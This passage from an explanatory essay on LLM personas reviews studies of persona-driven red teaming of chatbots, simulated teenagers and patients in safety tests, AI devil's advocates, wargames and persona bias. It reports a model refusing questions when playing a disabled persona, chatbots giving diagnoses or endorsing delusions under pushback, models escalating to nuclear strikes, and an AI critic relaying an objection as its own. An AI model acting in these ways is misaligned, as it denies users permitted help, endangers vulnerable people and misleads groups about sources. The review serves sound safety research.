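Deng and colleagues also built an interface in which people write personas and edit the resulting attacks. Eleven people who test AI systems in industry tried it. They rewrote prompts by hand for about ten minutes, used a tool based on risk categories and attack styles for ten minutes, and then worked with personas for about 30 minutes.

Ten of the eleven participants wrote a persona based on themselves, usually mentioning hobbies and background. Personas written in the third person had more expertise and cunning, such as a spy who had posed as an English teacher in Moscow. Participants were more reluctant to push towards harmful content when writing as themselves. One said, "Writing 'I' felt too close and I kept pulling back." A fictional character can help testers try things they would otherwise avoid, but it may take the test further from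 what real users do. Another participant thought that most of the generated prompts sounded like outsiders describing a group, a sign of the stereotyping that personas are prone to.

All the participants were surprised by prompts generated from their own personas, and several used suggestions they didn't intend to follow to find new ideas when they were stuck. Success correlated strongly with the number of edits participants made to generated prompts (r = 0.79) and negatively with the number of personas they wrote (r = −0.68). One participant wrote four personas, made nine edits and had four successful attacks, while the participant who wrote the most personas made three edits and had no successful attacks.

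Deng and colleagues conclude that testers should spend more effort on editing than on writing further personas. That may be right, but writing a new persona takes time away from editing, and people who edit more presumably also make more attempts. The correlations are only suggestive because the study had eleven participants, recruited through the researchers' own contacts. Everyone also used the persona tool last, after about 20 minutes of practice with the other methods, so the study can't show that the tool works better than those methods.

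### What human red teams bring

OpenAI chooses human testers to suit the system. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists profession, education, gender, age, location and languages as characteristics that a team might need to vary. The company gave priority to fields such as natural science and cybersecurity for GPT-4, but focused more on misinformation and bias for the image generator DALL-E 3. Outside testers also know things that a persona description doesn't supply, such as the politics of their region. Those who tried GPT-4o's speech feature found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice, which is hard to anticipate in a list of risk categories.

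Outside testers can reduce conflicts of interest, but Ahmad and colleagues point out that some of these testers have research or business interests of their own and benefit from seeing a model early. A human red team is therefore not necessarily impartial.

Microsoft's red team plays ordinary users as well as attackers. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful answer is probably worse when a user triggers it by accident than when someone works to extract it. The team automates generating and scoring attacks, but relies on people for specialist knowledge, cultural understanding and emotional judgement. In one exercise, testers played users in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one, in long conversations with a chatbot. The team also found flaws that testing with personas in chat would miss, such as an outdated component in a video application that could expose internal systems.

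PersonaTeaming assumes that a tester's identity changes what they find. Deng and colleagues cite earlier research for this, but neither version of their study compares testers from different backgrounds. The OpenAI and Microsoft accounts recommend diverse teams from experience and don't measure the effect either. An experiment could measure it by giving testers from several backgrounds the same chatbot and the same number of hours, then counting the flaws that only one group found. Running matching personas on the same chatbot would show whether they find those flaws too. For now, higher success rates don't show that personas can replace the people they describe, and Deng and colleagues state in the 2025 version that they didn't design their method to imitate those people realistically.

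### Simulated teenagers and patients

Safety tests increasingly use simulated people when exposing real ones to a potentially dangerous chatbot would be unethical. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), one of the largest of these tests, covered 18 chatbots in 32,555 conversations with simulated teenagers aged 13 to 17.

Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, each with an opening message, facts the teenager might reveal later, and a description of a safe response. GPT-5.6 Terra played the teenagers for up to 20 exchanges. At certain points, the software copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different reply from the teenager. If the chatbot suggested telling a parent, for instance, the teenager agreed in one copy and declined in another. The copies were identical up to that point, so a consistent difference afterwards could be traced to the teenager's behaviour. Another model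 then judged the conversations against 22 safety criteria.

When teenagers pushed back against a refusal, chatbots became 11.8 percentage points more likely to offer a mental health diagnosis and 9.7 points more likely to fail on medication advice. When teenagers declined outside help, failures to discourage emotional dependence rose by 17.6 points. Mock and colleagues also told the chatbots that the user was a teenager and explained how to respond safely. This cut failures on emotional dependence from 54% to 15%, but the failure rate for indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%.

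The overall failure rates were 43.3% without those instructions and 24.9% with them. These figures are higher than the failure rate per conversation, because a chatbot failed a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any of about nine versions. If each version independently had a 6% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in nine would be 1 − 0.94⁹, or 43%. The versions share much of their text, so the real rate per conversation was higher than 6%. In the comparison of accepting and declining help, the rates per conversation without the instructions were 19.9% and 23.7%, respectively.

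Clinicians, rather than teenagers, judged whether the simulated teenagers were convincing. In the trial used to select the simulator, they rated Terra "very realistic" in 7 of 12 assessments and "mostly realistic" in the other 5. Weilnhammer and colleagues report similar results from 27 clinicians, who rated their simulated conversations 4.15 out of 5 for realism on average. *VERA-MH* (2026) questions what such ratings mean, because clinicians are probably most familiar with therapy sessions, and people tend to be much more direct with a chatbot than with a therapist.

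Ten clinicians also checked SAFE-Teen's judge on 30 conversations. The judge matched their majority view 91% of the time, but most of those decisions were about whether a criterion applied. On the 58 applicable responses compared, agreement was weaker, at 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

Comparisons with people give more reason for caution. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators play customers of an airline or a shop, with the same 165 tasks and AI agent. On a 100-point index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The simulated customers were too cooperative, gave all their information at once and rarely objected when the agent made a mistake, so the agent succeeded more often than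 it did with people. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing customers. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also finds a large gap between real users and 24 simulators in coding and writing tasks.

Zhou and colleagues' study involved booking flights, which is very different from discussing self-harm, and the people in it were themselves playing assigned customers. Still, a simulated teenager who cooperates too readily would seriously weaken a safety test, because SAFE-Teen's chatbots failed more often when the teenager resisted. Mock and colleagues reduced this problem by scripting the resistance, but scripts can only include behaviour that the clinicians thought of, and a simulator may not produce other realistic behaviour without instructions.

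Human testers have a related limitation. Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, point out that someone playing a patient isn't affected by the conversation as a patient would be, so harm that builds up over several sessions won't appear. They simulated 15 patients with alcohol problems and tracked each patient's hopelessness and other feelings on a five-point scale as therapy went on. Over 369 sessions with six AI agents, they found failures such as agents endorsing patients' delusions. But a model also produces the hopelessness scores, which predict how a patient would feel. Checking them would require records of how real patients responded to similar conversations.

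## Using personas to argue or play the opposing side

A persona can oppose a plan as a critic or as an adversary. A critic argues against the plan to make the planners think harder, and it can help even if nobody like it exists. An adversary plays an opponent the plan has to withstand, such as a rival government or criminal gang, and it is useful only if it acts like the real one.

Suppose all five of the hospital's managers want to spend this year's security budget on faster backups. The alternative is to divide the network into sections, so that malware on one ward can't spread to the others. Before the managers vote, the head of IT wants a persona to argue for dividing the network.

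### How people respond to an assigned critic

In 1587 the Catholic Church began appointing a devil's advocate to argue against candidates for sainthood, and many organisations now give someone that role in meetings. The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether an assigned devil's advocate works as well as sincere disagreement, and describes two experiments in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

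In the first, participants discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. They all favoured less than $150,000. The other members' messages were scripted, and in some groups one member argued for a much larger sum. That member was either a sincere dissenter or someone the experimenter had asked to play devil's advocate, and made the same arguments in both cases. When participants listed their thoughts afterwards, those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for their original view.

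Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one the group knew agreed with the assigned argument, one it knew disagreed, and one whose view it didn't know. The sincere dissenter was better than all three at getting people to come up with solutions to a management problem. Being asked to make the argument removed the benefit even when the group knew the advocate believed it.

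Nemeth suggests that people engage less with someone who is playing a part, because they can't change that person's mind. Another reason, according to *Creating contrarian teams*, a book extract in Business Standard, is that assigned advocates gain little by pressing an unpopular case and often give up. That may be true in real meetings, but it can't explain Nemeth's results, since the advocates and dissenters used the same script.

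An assigned critic still seems to be better than none. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, cite earlier research in which devil's advocacy improved group performance compared with methods without conflict. Groups tend to look for information that supports their favourite option, and Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) report that devil's advocacy reduces this bias, though less than real disagreement does. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), an experiment with 201 employees and managers, also found that real disagreement worked better than devil's advocacy. Greitemeyer, Schultz-Hardt and Frey (2008), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, found that groups were less inclined to keep putting money into a losing option when they had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate.

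These studies mostly measured how people think and search for information. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) tested whether dissent leads to correct decisions, using a task with a right answer. In a hidden profile task, each member has only some of the facts, and the group can identify the best option only by combining them. In this study, 135 groups of three chose between four job candidates.

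| Members' preferences before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, but nobody preferred the best candidate | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and someone preferred the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Everyone had all the facts from the start | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Disagreement helped even when nobody in the group preferred the best candidate at the start. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the available information, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed. Groups did better still when someone already preferred the best candidate. The hospital's managers all favour the same option, so if they are wrong, they are in the same position as the groups in the first row.

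### Whether a persona can be more than an assigned critic

A persona is an assigned critic because somebody prompted it to object. It has nothing to lose by persisting, which may solve the problem of advocates who give up. It doesn't solve the problem Nemeth found, since the managers will know the persona is playing a part. However, Nemeth's participants believed they were dealing with people, and managers may react differently to software.

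One way round this is to have the persona pass on a real person's objection. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) describes a system in which a group member who is reluctant to speak up can privately message an AI devil's advocate, which rewords the objection and presents it to the group as its own. A hospital technician who knows that a backup failed in March could use this system to report the failure without openly contradicting the boss. The group learns a fact that no model could have supplied, but it doesn't see a colleague who believes the objection, and seeing one is what made the difference in Nemeth's experiments. The group is also misled about where the objection came from and can't ask the technician what happened.

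The head of IT could also ask a model which option it prefers before assigning it a persona, without revealing what the managers want. If several base models choose to divide the network, the head of IT can truthfully tell the managers that nobody told the models to disagree. This is closer to sincere dissent, although we would need an experiment to learn whether managers would treat it that way.

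The managers could also argue against themselves. Nemeth, interviewed by Schlitz in *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, describes an investment firm, Finchwood Capital, that does this after it has chosen a stock. Staff spend several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong, and must then answer questions about it. Nemeth considers this about as close to a real dissenter as a procedure can get. A model could write such a memo in a minute, but much of the benefit presumably comes from the days people spend thinking about it. A persona would be more useful for questioning the memo's author.

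### An AI critic for junior staff

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, tested an AI devil's advocate on 48 people in South Korea. Groups of three "seniors" and one "junior" made decisions such as which employee to promote. The seniors' briefing favoured stability and the junior's favoured an ambitious choice. The seniors could decide whether the junior deserved a bonus, so the junior had a reason to keep quiet. Every group held one discussion without AI and one in which GPT-4o posted a counterargument after about every eight messages.

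Average satisfaction with the outcome rose from 5.31 to 5.89 on a seven-point scale, and juniors' satisfaction rose from 4.08 to 4.96. Psychological safety, or how safe people felt to speak up, rose from 5.38 to 5.65, but that difference could easily be due to chance. One junior said of the AI's objections, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." A senior found the objections useful at first but later "kind of tended to ignore" them.

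The tasks had no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether the decisions improved. Hearing objections to a decision may also make people more satisfied with it, even if the objections changed nothing. The hospital's managers could then leave the meeting more confident in the same untested backups.

### Two trials with correct answers

Two larger trials used hidden profile tasks, and their results point in different directions.

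*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,475 people in 281 groups. In each group, five decision makers had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Eldoron scored 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0, counting each favourable fact as +1 and each unfavourable fact as −1. But each person saw only some of the facts, which made Myloria look best to everyone.

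Some groups had a GPT-4o facilitator that posted a message every 90 seconds to get everyone to share what they knew and to keep track of the pros and cons. It had no facts about the cities and no instructions to disagree. Out of 30 possible facts, groups with this facilitator mentioned 2.9 more than groups without one. Everyone contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the groups with the facilitator, compared with 39% of those without.

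Yet only 23% of the AI-facilitated groups chose Eldoron, compared with 31% of groups without help and 30% of those with a human facilitator. These differences could be due to chance. If the AI-facilitated groups had added up the facts they mentioned, 63% would have chosen Eldoron. Many groups therefore had enough information to reject Myloria and chose it anyway. Across all groups, the choice between the two cities was almost twice as strongly related to Myloria's score as to Eldoron's. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that people kept favouring the city that had looked best to them at the start.

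*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result with 414 people in 138 groups of three. The groups had to choose the professor with the most "exceptional" ratings. After each message, GPT-5 scored how helpful it would be to summarise the discussion, nudge a quiet member or play devil's advocate. If the highest score was above 70 out of 100, GPT-5 wrote that type of message. In one version everyone saw these messages, and in the other each member had a private facilitator.

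Without AI, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) agreed unanimously on the best candidate, compared with 26 of 46 (56.5%) in each AI version. The odds of success were 2.69 times as high in each AI version, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.15 to 6.28, so the true effect could be small or very large.

| | Alsobay and colleagues | Córdova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Members' first preferences | All for the same wrong city | Each for a different candidate, one of them the best |
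| How to find the best option | Weigh facts for and against | Count the "exceptional" ratings |
| When the AI spoke | Every 90 seconds, or when addressed | When it judged that a message would help |
| Did it argue against the group? | No | Yes, mainly when the group agreed quickly |
| What counted as success | Most members chose the best option | All members chose the best option |
| Success without AI | 31% | 32.6% |
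| Success with AI | 23% | 56.5% |

The trials differed in too many ways, including the model and the size of the groups, to credit the devil's advocate. The members' first preferences may matter most. In the second trial, every group started with real disagreement and had someone who favoured the best candidate. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' groups did well without AI in that situation. The facilitator may have helped mainly by getting people to listen to the member who favoured the best candidate.

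Córdova and colleagues also didn't test the devil's advocate on its own. Nearly everyone in the AI groups saw a summary, while 56% of people with a private facilitator and 76% of those with a shared one saw a devil's advocate message. The two versions had the same success rate, so there is no sign that more dissent led to more correct decisions. This is weak evidence, because the AI usually dissented when a group was agreeing quickly, and such groups may be more or less likely to be right than others. A better test would run the same facilitator with and without its devil's advocate messages.

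The facilitator couldn't see the ratings, but its prompt listed which member had private information about which subject, such as teaching or funding. It could therefore direct a question about teaching to the person who knew the answer, an advantage few real critics have.

Only a unanimous vote for the best candidate counted as correct, and AI made unanimous votes more likely. Some of the gain may therefore come from groups that would otherwise have voted two to one for the best candidate. Making those votes unanimous is an improvement if a decision requires unanimity, but it would not change the outcome in a group that decides by majority.

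Neither trial tested the hospital's situation, in which everyone starts with the same preference and an AI argues against it. The first trial suggests that a neutral facilitator won't be enough if the managers are wrong. They may need someone to argue directly for dividing the network, and it is unclear how well a persona can do that.

### Playing the adversary in a wargame

A critic's arguments can be useful even if no real person would make them, but an adversary has to be realistic, because a plan that works against an unrealistic adversary may fail against the real one.

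*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts with simulated players in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts formed 48 teams, and each team advised the US president over two moves, choosing from 21 actions that ranged from diplomacy to an invasion. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game. Each model wrote a discussion between six imaginary players and then chose the team's actions. The simulated players were also on the American side, and a script determined what China did. The study therefore shows how well models imitate American advisers, and only indirectly how well they would play an enemy.

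GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the human teams did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The models also differed in strategy. For example, GPT-3.5 was more likely than the other two to fire at Chinese vessels. It fired more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of these was to avoid escalation.

Lamparth and colleagues varied the players' background characteristics, such as profession, age and gender, and found no significant difference. They then described everyone on a team as a strict pacifist, or everyone as an aggressive sociopath. Even these descriptions had no significant effect on any model's actions in either move.

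Hogan and Brennen (2024) got the opposite result in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*. In their game, the leaders of two invented countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia, want the same province. Each leader describes a plan in free text without seeing the other's, and a model acting as moderator writes an account of the next year. Each leader is either a dove, whose goal is to "avoid war at all costs", or a hawk, who will pursue national aims "even if it requires starting a war". Hogan and Brennen ran each combination 20 times.

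| Azuristan's leader | Crimsonia's leader | Runs with armed conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Dove | Dove | 1 of 20 |
| Dove | Hawk | 4 of 20 |
| Hawk | Hawk | 14 of 20 |

The difference between one conflict and four could easily be chance, but the jump to 14 almost certainly isn't. Hogan and Brennen present this as evidence that personas can affect a wargame, and contrast it with Lamparth and colleagues' finding.

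What the personas contained may partly explain why the studies' results differ. "Aggressive sociopath" describes a temperament and leaves the model to work out what such a person would do, while the hawk persona includes a goal and the view that war is an acceptable way to achieve it. Lamparth and colleagues' teams also had orders from the president, which may have outweighed their temperaments. In addition, one model wrote the lines for all six American advisers, who had to choose from a list, whereas Hogan and Brennen's leaders each answered separately.

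A goal is therefore more likely than a temperament to change what an adversary does. But we learn little about hawks from their behaviour here, because the prompt had told them that they could start a war. Hogan and Brennen advise against relying on the exact frequencies. If the hospital tells a simulated gang to attack no matter what and the gang attacks in 14 of 20 runs, that result is weak evidence of how often real gangs would attack.

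Goals and constraints from case records would make a better persona for the gang. "You want payment within a week, you have two people who can negotiate, and you leave targets that would take more than ten days to break into" gives the model more to reason with than "You are a ruthless criminal," which mostly describes temperament. The hospital can then change one constraint at a time and see whether dividing the network makes the gang give up.

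### Newer models and older warnings

Newer models are still willing to escalate. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. The taboo against nuclear weapons didn't stop them from escalating, and they occasionally launched a strategic nuclear attack. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever chose to accommodate the other side or withdraw, even under acute pressure.

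Real leaders sometimes back down, as the Soviet Union did when it removed its missiles from Cuba in 1962. If a simulated adversary never concedes, any plan that depends on deterrence or a negotiated retreat will look worse than it should. A planner might then reject a good diplomatic option because of this tendency in the model.

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises two earlier studies. In the first, models controlled eight simulated nations for 14 days and chose from 27 actions. All the models escalated at first, in no predictable pattern. In the second, Llama 3.1 8B escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and models were most aggressive when they played the United States. The assigned country therefore affected the models' behaviour, unlike the advisers' temperaments in Lamparth and colleagues' game. As with risk estimates, anyone who uses a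 simulated adversary should run it on more than one base model.

### Personas that soften or give in

Developers train chat models to be helpful and agreeable, which may be why the models seem to play hostile characters too gently in conversation. Lamparth and colleagues describe "farcical harmony" among their simulated advisers, who made short statements and rarely disagreed. Emphasising in the prompt that the players had to reach agreement through discussion didn't help, although GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote better discussions than GPT-3.5. The simulated airline and shop customers in the last section were also too cooperative.

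But agreeable conversation can accompany aggressive decisions. The longer the advisers' simulated discussions were, the more aggressive the actions they chose tended to be. Someone who read only the transcripts might have thought these teams were cautious. People who run wargames should therefore judge the adversary by its actions, such as how often it attacks or what ransom it accepts.

A critic persona may also give in to the majority, as Opus 4.1's lone dissenter did on the ransom question. GPT-5.1's lone dissenter held firm. A critic that gives in is useless in a meeting where everyone disagrees with it, but one that never changes its mind isn't much better, because the managers can't learn anything from arguing with it.

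A persona should change its position only for a good reason. The head of IT can test the critic for this before the meeting by giving it two replies in separate conversations. One says only that the managers have discussed the matter and feel comfortable with their plan. The other includes a report showing that the hospital restored all its records from a backup in six hours. A good critic would hold its position after the first reply and reconsider after the second. The same test works for a simulated gang, which shouldn't halve its ransom demand just because the hospital asks politely, but might if the hospital shows it can recover without paying.

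### Writing a brief for the critic

The following steps draw on these studies, but no experiment has tested them as a package.

1. Ask people for their own views first. Each manager should privately write down a preference and the reasons for it. If anyone already wants to divide the network, that person should speak before the persona does, because real disagreement generally works better than the assigned kind.
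2. Choose a critic with relevant knowledge. *Creating contrarian teams* recommends giving roles to experts with different knowledge or perspectives instead of appointing artificial dissenters. "A network engineer who has helped hospitals recover from ransomware" is better than "a harsh sceptic", provided that the evidence includes reports of such recoveries.
3. Have it argue for a specific alternative. Córdova and colleagues told their devil's advocate to state the group's current preference, pick a rival candidate and give strong reasons for choosing it. Lee and colleagues also recommend detailed counterarguments with supporting information, since AI critics' general objections often lack the depth to challenge a group.
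4. Let it find nothing wrong. A critic that must always object will object to good plans too, so the fact that it objects tells the managers nothing. They should judge the objection by its evidence.
5. Choose the right moment. During a discussion, the critic should be brief and speak when people start to agree. Córdova and colleagues limited messages to 75 words. In Alsobay and colleagues' trial, where the AI's messages averaged 79 words and arrived every 90 seconds, people found it more distracting than a human facilitator. A longer written case is better before the meeting, when people have time to read it.
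6. Decide who has to respond. Otherwise its objections may go nowhere, as the US Central Command red team's did. One manager should answer the critic's strongest objection in writing before the vote.

For the hospital, the brief might read:

> The hospital's managers plan to spend this year's security budget on faster backups. You are a network engineer who has helped hospitals recover from ransomware. Make the strongest honest case for dividing the network instead. Identify the assumption that matters most to the backup plan. Give at most three reasons to doubt it, most serious first, and name the document that supports each. Say when you are guessing, and do not invent incidents or figures. If the evidence does not support a serious objection, say so. If someone disagrees, change your position only if they give new evidence or point out a mistake, and say what changed your mind. Finish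 by suggesting one test the hospital could run this month to help settle the question.

A good answer would probably question whether the backups work and suggest restoring one ward's records to see how long it takes. The managers could do that before they vote.

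## How an assigned identity distorts a model's answers

Suppose the hospital wants to know how patients would cope if ransomware shut down its systems, and adds some simulated patients to the panel. One is a retired teacher who goes to church every Sunday, and another is a wheelchair user who left school at 16. The security personas' job titles mostly affected what the model looked for, but a religion, a disability or a level of schooling makes it imitate a particular sort of person, which models often do badly.

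### Identities that lower a model's scores

Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Runs Deep*, had four models answer 24 sets of questions, on subjects from mathematics to law, as 19 personas such as "a physically-disabled person" and "a lifelong Republican". The correct answer to a chemistry question does not depend on any of these identities.

When asked directly, ChatGPT-3.5 denied that disability affects mathematical ability. But it scored 33% lower as a physically disabled person than as an able-bodied one, and the gap was statistically significant on 23 of the 24 test sets. Refusals made up 58% of the disabled persona's errors, and in many of them the model gave the disability as the reason. The other errors were ordinary mistakes with no sign of a stereotype. When the persona was described only as religious, the model's accuracy in college chemistry fell 69% from its usual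 level. The man, woman and Caucasian personas did about as well overall as "a human". Telling the model not to make stereotypical assumptions hardly helped.

The wording of the persona prompts probably contributed. One of them included the instruction to "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona". To follow it, the model had to infer what a disabled person wouldn't know, with little except stereotypes as a basis.

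These models are old, and the large losses may have mostly disappeared. Even in 2023, GPT-4-Turbo did significantly worse on at least one set of questions for 42% of the personas, compared with 80% for ChatGPT-3.5. *From Single to Societal* (2025) found that accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, stayed fairly stable across personas. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) found that different demographic personas gave nearly the same answers on tasks such as judging the tone of film reviews, though the Qwen3 model consistently did worse with a persona than without one. Neither study repeats the original experiment with its disabled and religious personas. The earlier results on names and favourite colours also suggest that irrelevant details can still do harm.

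*From Single to Societal* found much larger effects when personas talked to each other. Their demographic details changed how readily other personas trusted them and how firmly they held their own positions. In an open discussion among the hospital's personas, an irrelevant detail about the senior nurse could determine whether the others take up a warning about the wards. Anonymous summaries should reduce this problem, so there is good reason to keep that part of the Delphi method. These results are another reason to leave demographic details out of personas that estimate probabilities.

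### Imitations of a group by outsiders

Simulated patients need an identity, because the hospital wants to know how different patients would react. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) explains why models may get those reactions wrong.

People seldom state their identity when they write online. A blind man who reviews a kettle usually doesn't mention that he is blind. When a text contains the words "a blind person", its writer may well be sighted. A model that learns which words tend to follow "a blind person" therefore learns partly from what sighted people think about blindness.

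To test this, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson put nine open-ended questions to 3,200 people and four models from 2023. The study covered 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some people answered as themselves, and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. Software then measured whether each model's answers were closer in wording and meaning to the group's own answers or to outsiders' imitations of it.

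When asked what life is like for members of the group, the personas of White people gave answers significantly closer to the imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons, compared with 18 of 24 for people with impaired vision and 16 of 24 for non-binary people. On questions where identity is merely relevant, such as immigration, the personas were significantly closer to the imitations in more than half of the comparisons for non-binary people, people with impaired vision, women and Generation Z, but in only 15 of 48 for White people. The effect disappeared in tasks such as deciding whether a message was offensive, where the personas made little difference to the answers.

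In one example, GPT-4 discussed immigration as a person with impaired vision and mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". Most blind people's views on immigration presumably have little to do with whether they can see such images. If the hospital asked a similar persona about a computer shutdown, it might get a moving account of walking down dark corridors, but it might not learn that a blind patient can't fill in the paper forms that replace the computers.

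In many comparisons, giving a model a name such as "Darnell Pierre" instead of a label such as "a Black man" brought its answers closer to those of Black men and women, though not all the way. The name may lead the model towards text by Black men, because authors' names often appear beside their writing, whereas the label leads it towards text about them. But a name doesn't reveal that someone is blind or non-binary, and those are two of the groups the models misportrayed most consistently.

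### Members of a group who sound alike

The same study examined flattening, which means portraying the members of a group as more alike than they are. If the hospital asks 20 simulated pensioners what they would do when the appointments line fails, and all 20 answer that they would call a relative, the hospital may not prepare for the real pensioners who would come to the emergency department instead.

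Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson blame the way models learn to predict text. Training penalises a model according to how little probability it gave to the words that actually came next, so they argue that it rewards the likelier answer and discourages variety. This explanation seems incomplete. If a share *pᵢ* of writers would continue a text with answer *i*, and the model gives that answer a probability of *qᵢ*, then the average penalty is

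*average penalty = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ*

Suppose 70% of pensioners would call a relative and 30% would come in person. Using natural logarithms, a model that predicts 70% and 30% has an average penalty of 0.61, while one that predicts 95% and 5% has an average penalty of 0.93. The penalty is lowest when the prediction matches the real shares, so this stage of training pushes a model to preserve minority answers, provided the training data contains enough of them.

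Later training may also narrow a model's answers. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, cite research by Kirk and colleagues showing that training on people's ratings of answers makes a model's output less diverse. They warn that this doesn't prove such training narrowed the answers of the models they tested.

In Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson's study, raising the sampling temperature made answers more varied but didn't solve the problem. Asking the same persona again doesn't help much either. Suchecki and Florès found that one persona's repeated answers varied only 12% as much as real people's answers do after accounting for those people's recorded characteristics.

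If the hospital only wants a wider range of ideas, it may not need demographic personas. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson recommend varying behaviour or political orientation instead, partly because sorting a panel by race or gender implies that people differ because of those traits. Descriptions such as "a patient who always arrives early" or "a patient who ignores letters" may also be more useful for planning a shutdown.

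### Biases in the personas a model invents

The hospital might let a model invent the patients, but the earlier election simulations showed that this can skew a panel's political views. *The Personality Trap* (Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) examines what kinds of people models invent when given only someone's answers to a personality questionnaire.

The researchers used 826 questionnaires that GPT-4o had filled in as simulated students, most of them women. Five models then generated a persona to match each one, with details such as age, race and religion. In a second version, the researchers changed the answers so that every questionnaire had the highest possible score for psychoticism, which, despite its name, mostly measures tough-mindedness and disregard for convention.

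| Share of invented people | GPT-4o, original answers | GPT-4o, highest psychoticism | GPT-3.5, original answers | GPT-3.5, highest psychoticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 99.0% | 90.4% | 88.6% | 90.4% |
| Female | 25.7% | 4.7% | 90.8% | 88.7% |
| Non-binary | 29.2% | 88.8% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| LGBTQ+ | 29.9% | 94.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Progressive | 34.6% | 97.7% | 16.5% | 38.7% |
| Conservative | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

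Neither model invented more than a handful of conservatives. GPT-4o also linked unconventional answers so strongly to being LGBTQ+ that almost all the people it invented in the second version were LGBTQ+. Several of the five models shared this tendency, but GPT-3.5 did not, so the bias depends on the base model.

This matters for red teaming, where developers may ask a model to invent reckless or hostile users. If nearly all of those users are young, white and progressive, the developers learn little about how their chatbot treats anyone else. The invented users also repeat an insulting association between a minority and antisocial behaviour.

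Unusual combinations of traits cause a further problem. Amidei and colleagues describe work by Liu and colleagues on "incongruous" personas, whose traits seldom occur together in survey data. A trade unionist who wants lower company taxes might be an example. Models' answers strayed further from what they should have been when they were given such personas, which risk assessors often need. The employee who gets past a hospital's security might be a nurse near retirement who writes software as a hobby, and a model given that description may keep only the traits it associates with nurses.

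Stereotypes can also be flattering. *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) discusses Persona-L, a program that lets designers talk to simulated people with Down syndrome. Society often describes people with Down syndrome as cheerful and affectionate, which sounds kind but leaves out most of a person's personality. A hospital that relied on a persona built on this stereotype might conclude that a patient would wait calmly through a ten-hour delay.

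Wu and colleagues added software that flags stereotyped sentences, then interviewed ten caregivers and professionals. The interviews showed that stereotypes are hard to define and can come from the tone of an answer or the design of the screen as well as from training data. The software scored 99% at detecting stereotypes about Down syndrome, but the test apparently included only 34 such sentences. GPT-4 had also expanded most of the examples from a set of 30, so real conversations may be much harder. The interviews didn't include people with Down syndrome.

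### Wrong differences between groups

Flattening might suggest that simulated groups will always look too similar. Two studies that attracted attention in October 2026 point in opposite directions.

Pipeline Mag's *Synthetic Users Match the Headline and Get the Segments Wrong* (2026), an AI-written article, summarises the first study, by Rachel Banawa of the Nielsen Norman Group, a design consultancy. Banawa asked 604 professionals and 120 simulated ones which terms they used for their work. Both samples mostly preferred terms containing "UX", short for user experience. But 93% of the simulated product managers used such terms, compared with 44% of the real ones, so the simulation understated a real difference between professions.

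Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, found exaggerated differences instead. They gave two Claude and two Llama models the demographic details of people who had answered the American General Social Survey or the World Values Survey, which covers 63 countries. They then calculated how much of the variation in answers these details explain, much as Hu and Collier had done.

Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but they explained up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. A marketing team that used the models to find which group held an attitude most strongly would have chosen the wrong group in 50% to 72% of cases. More capable models were no better.

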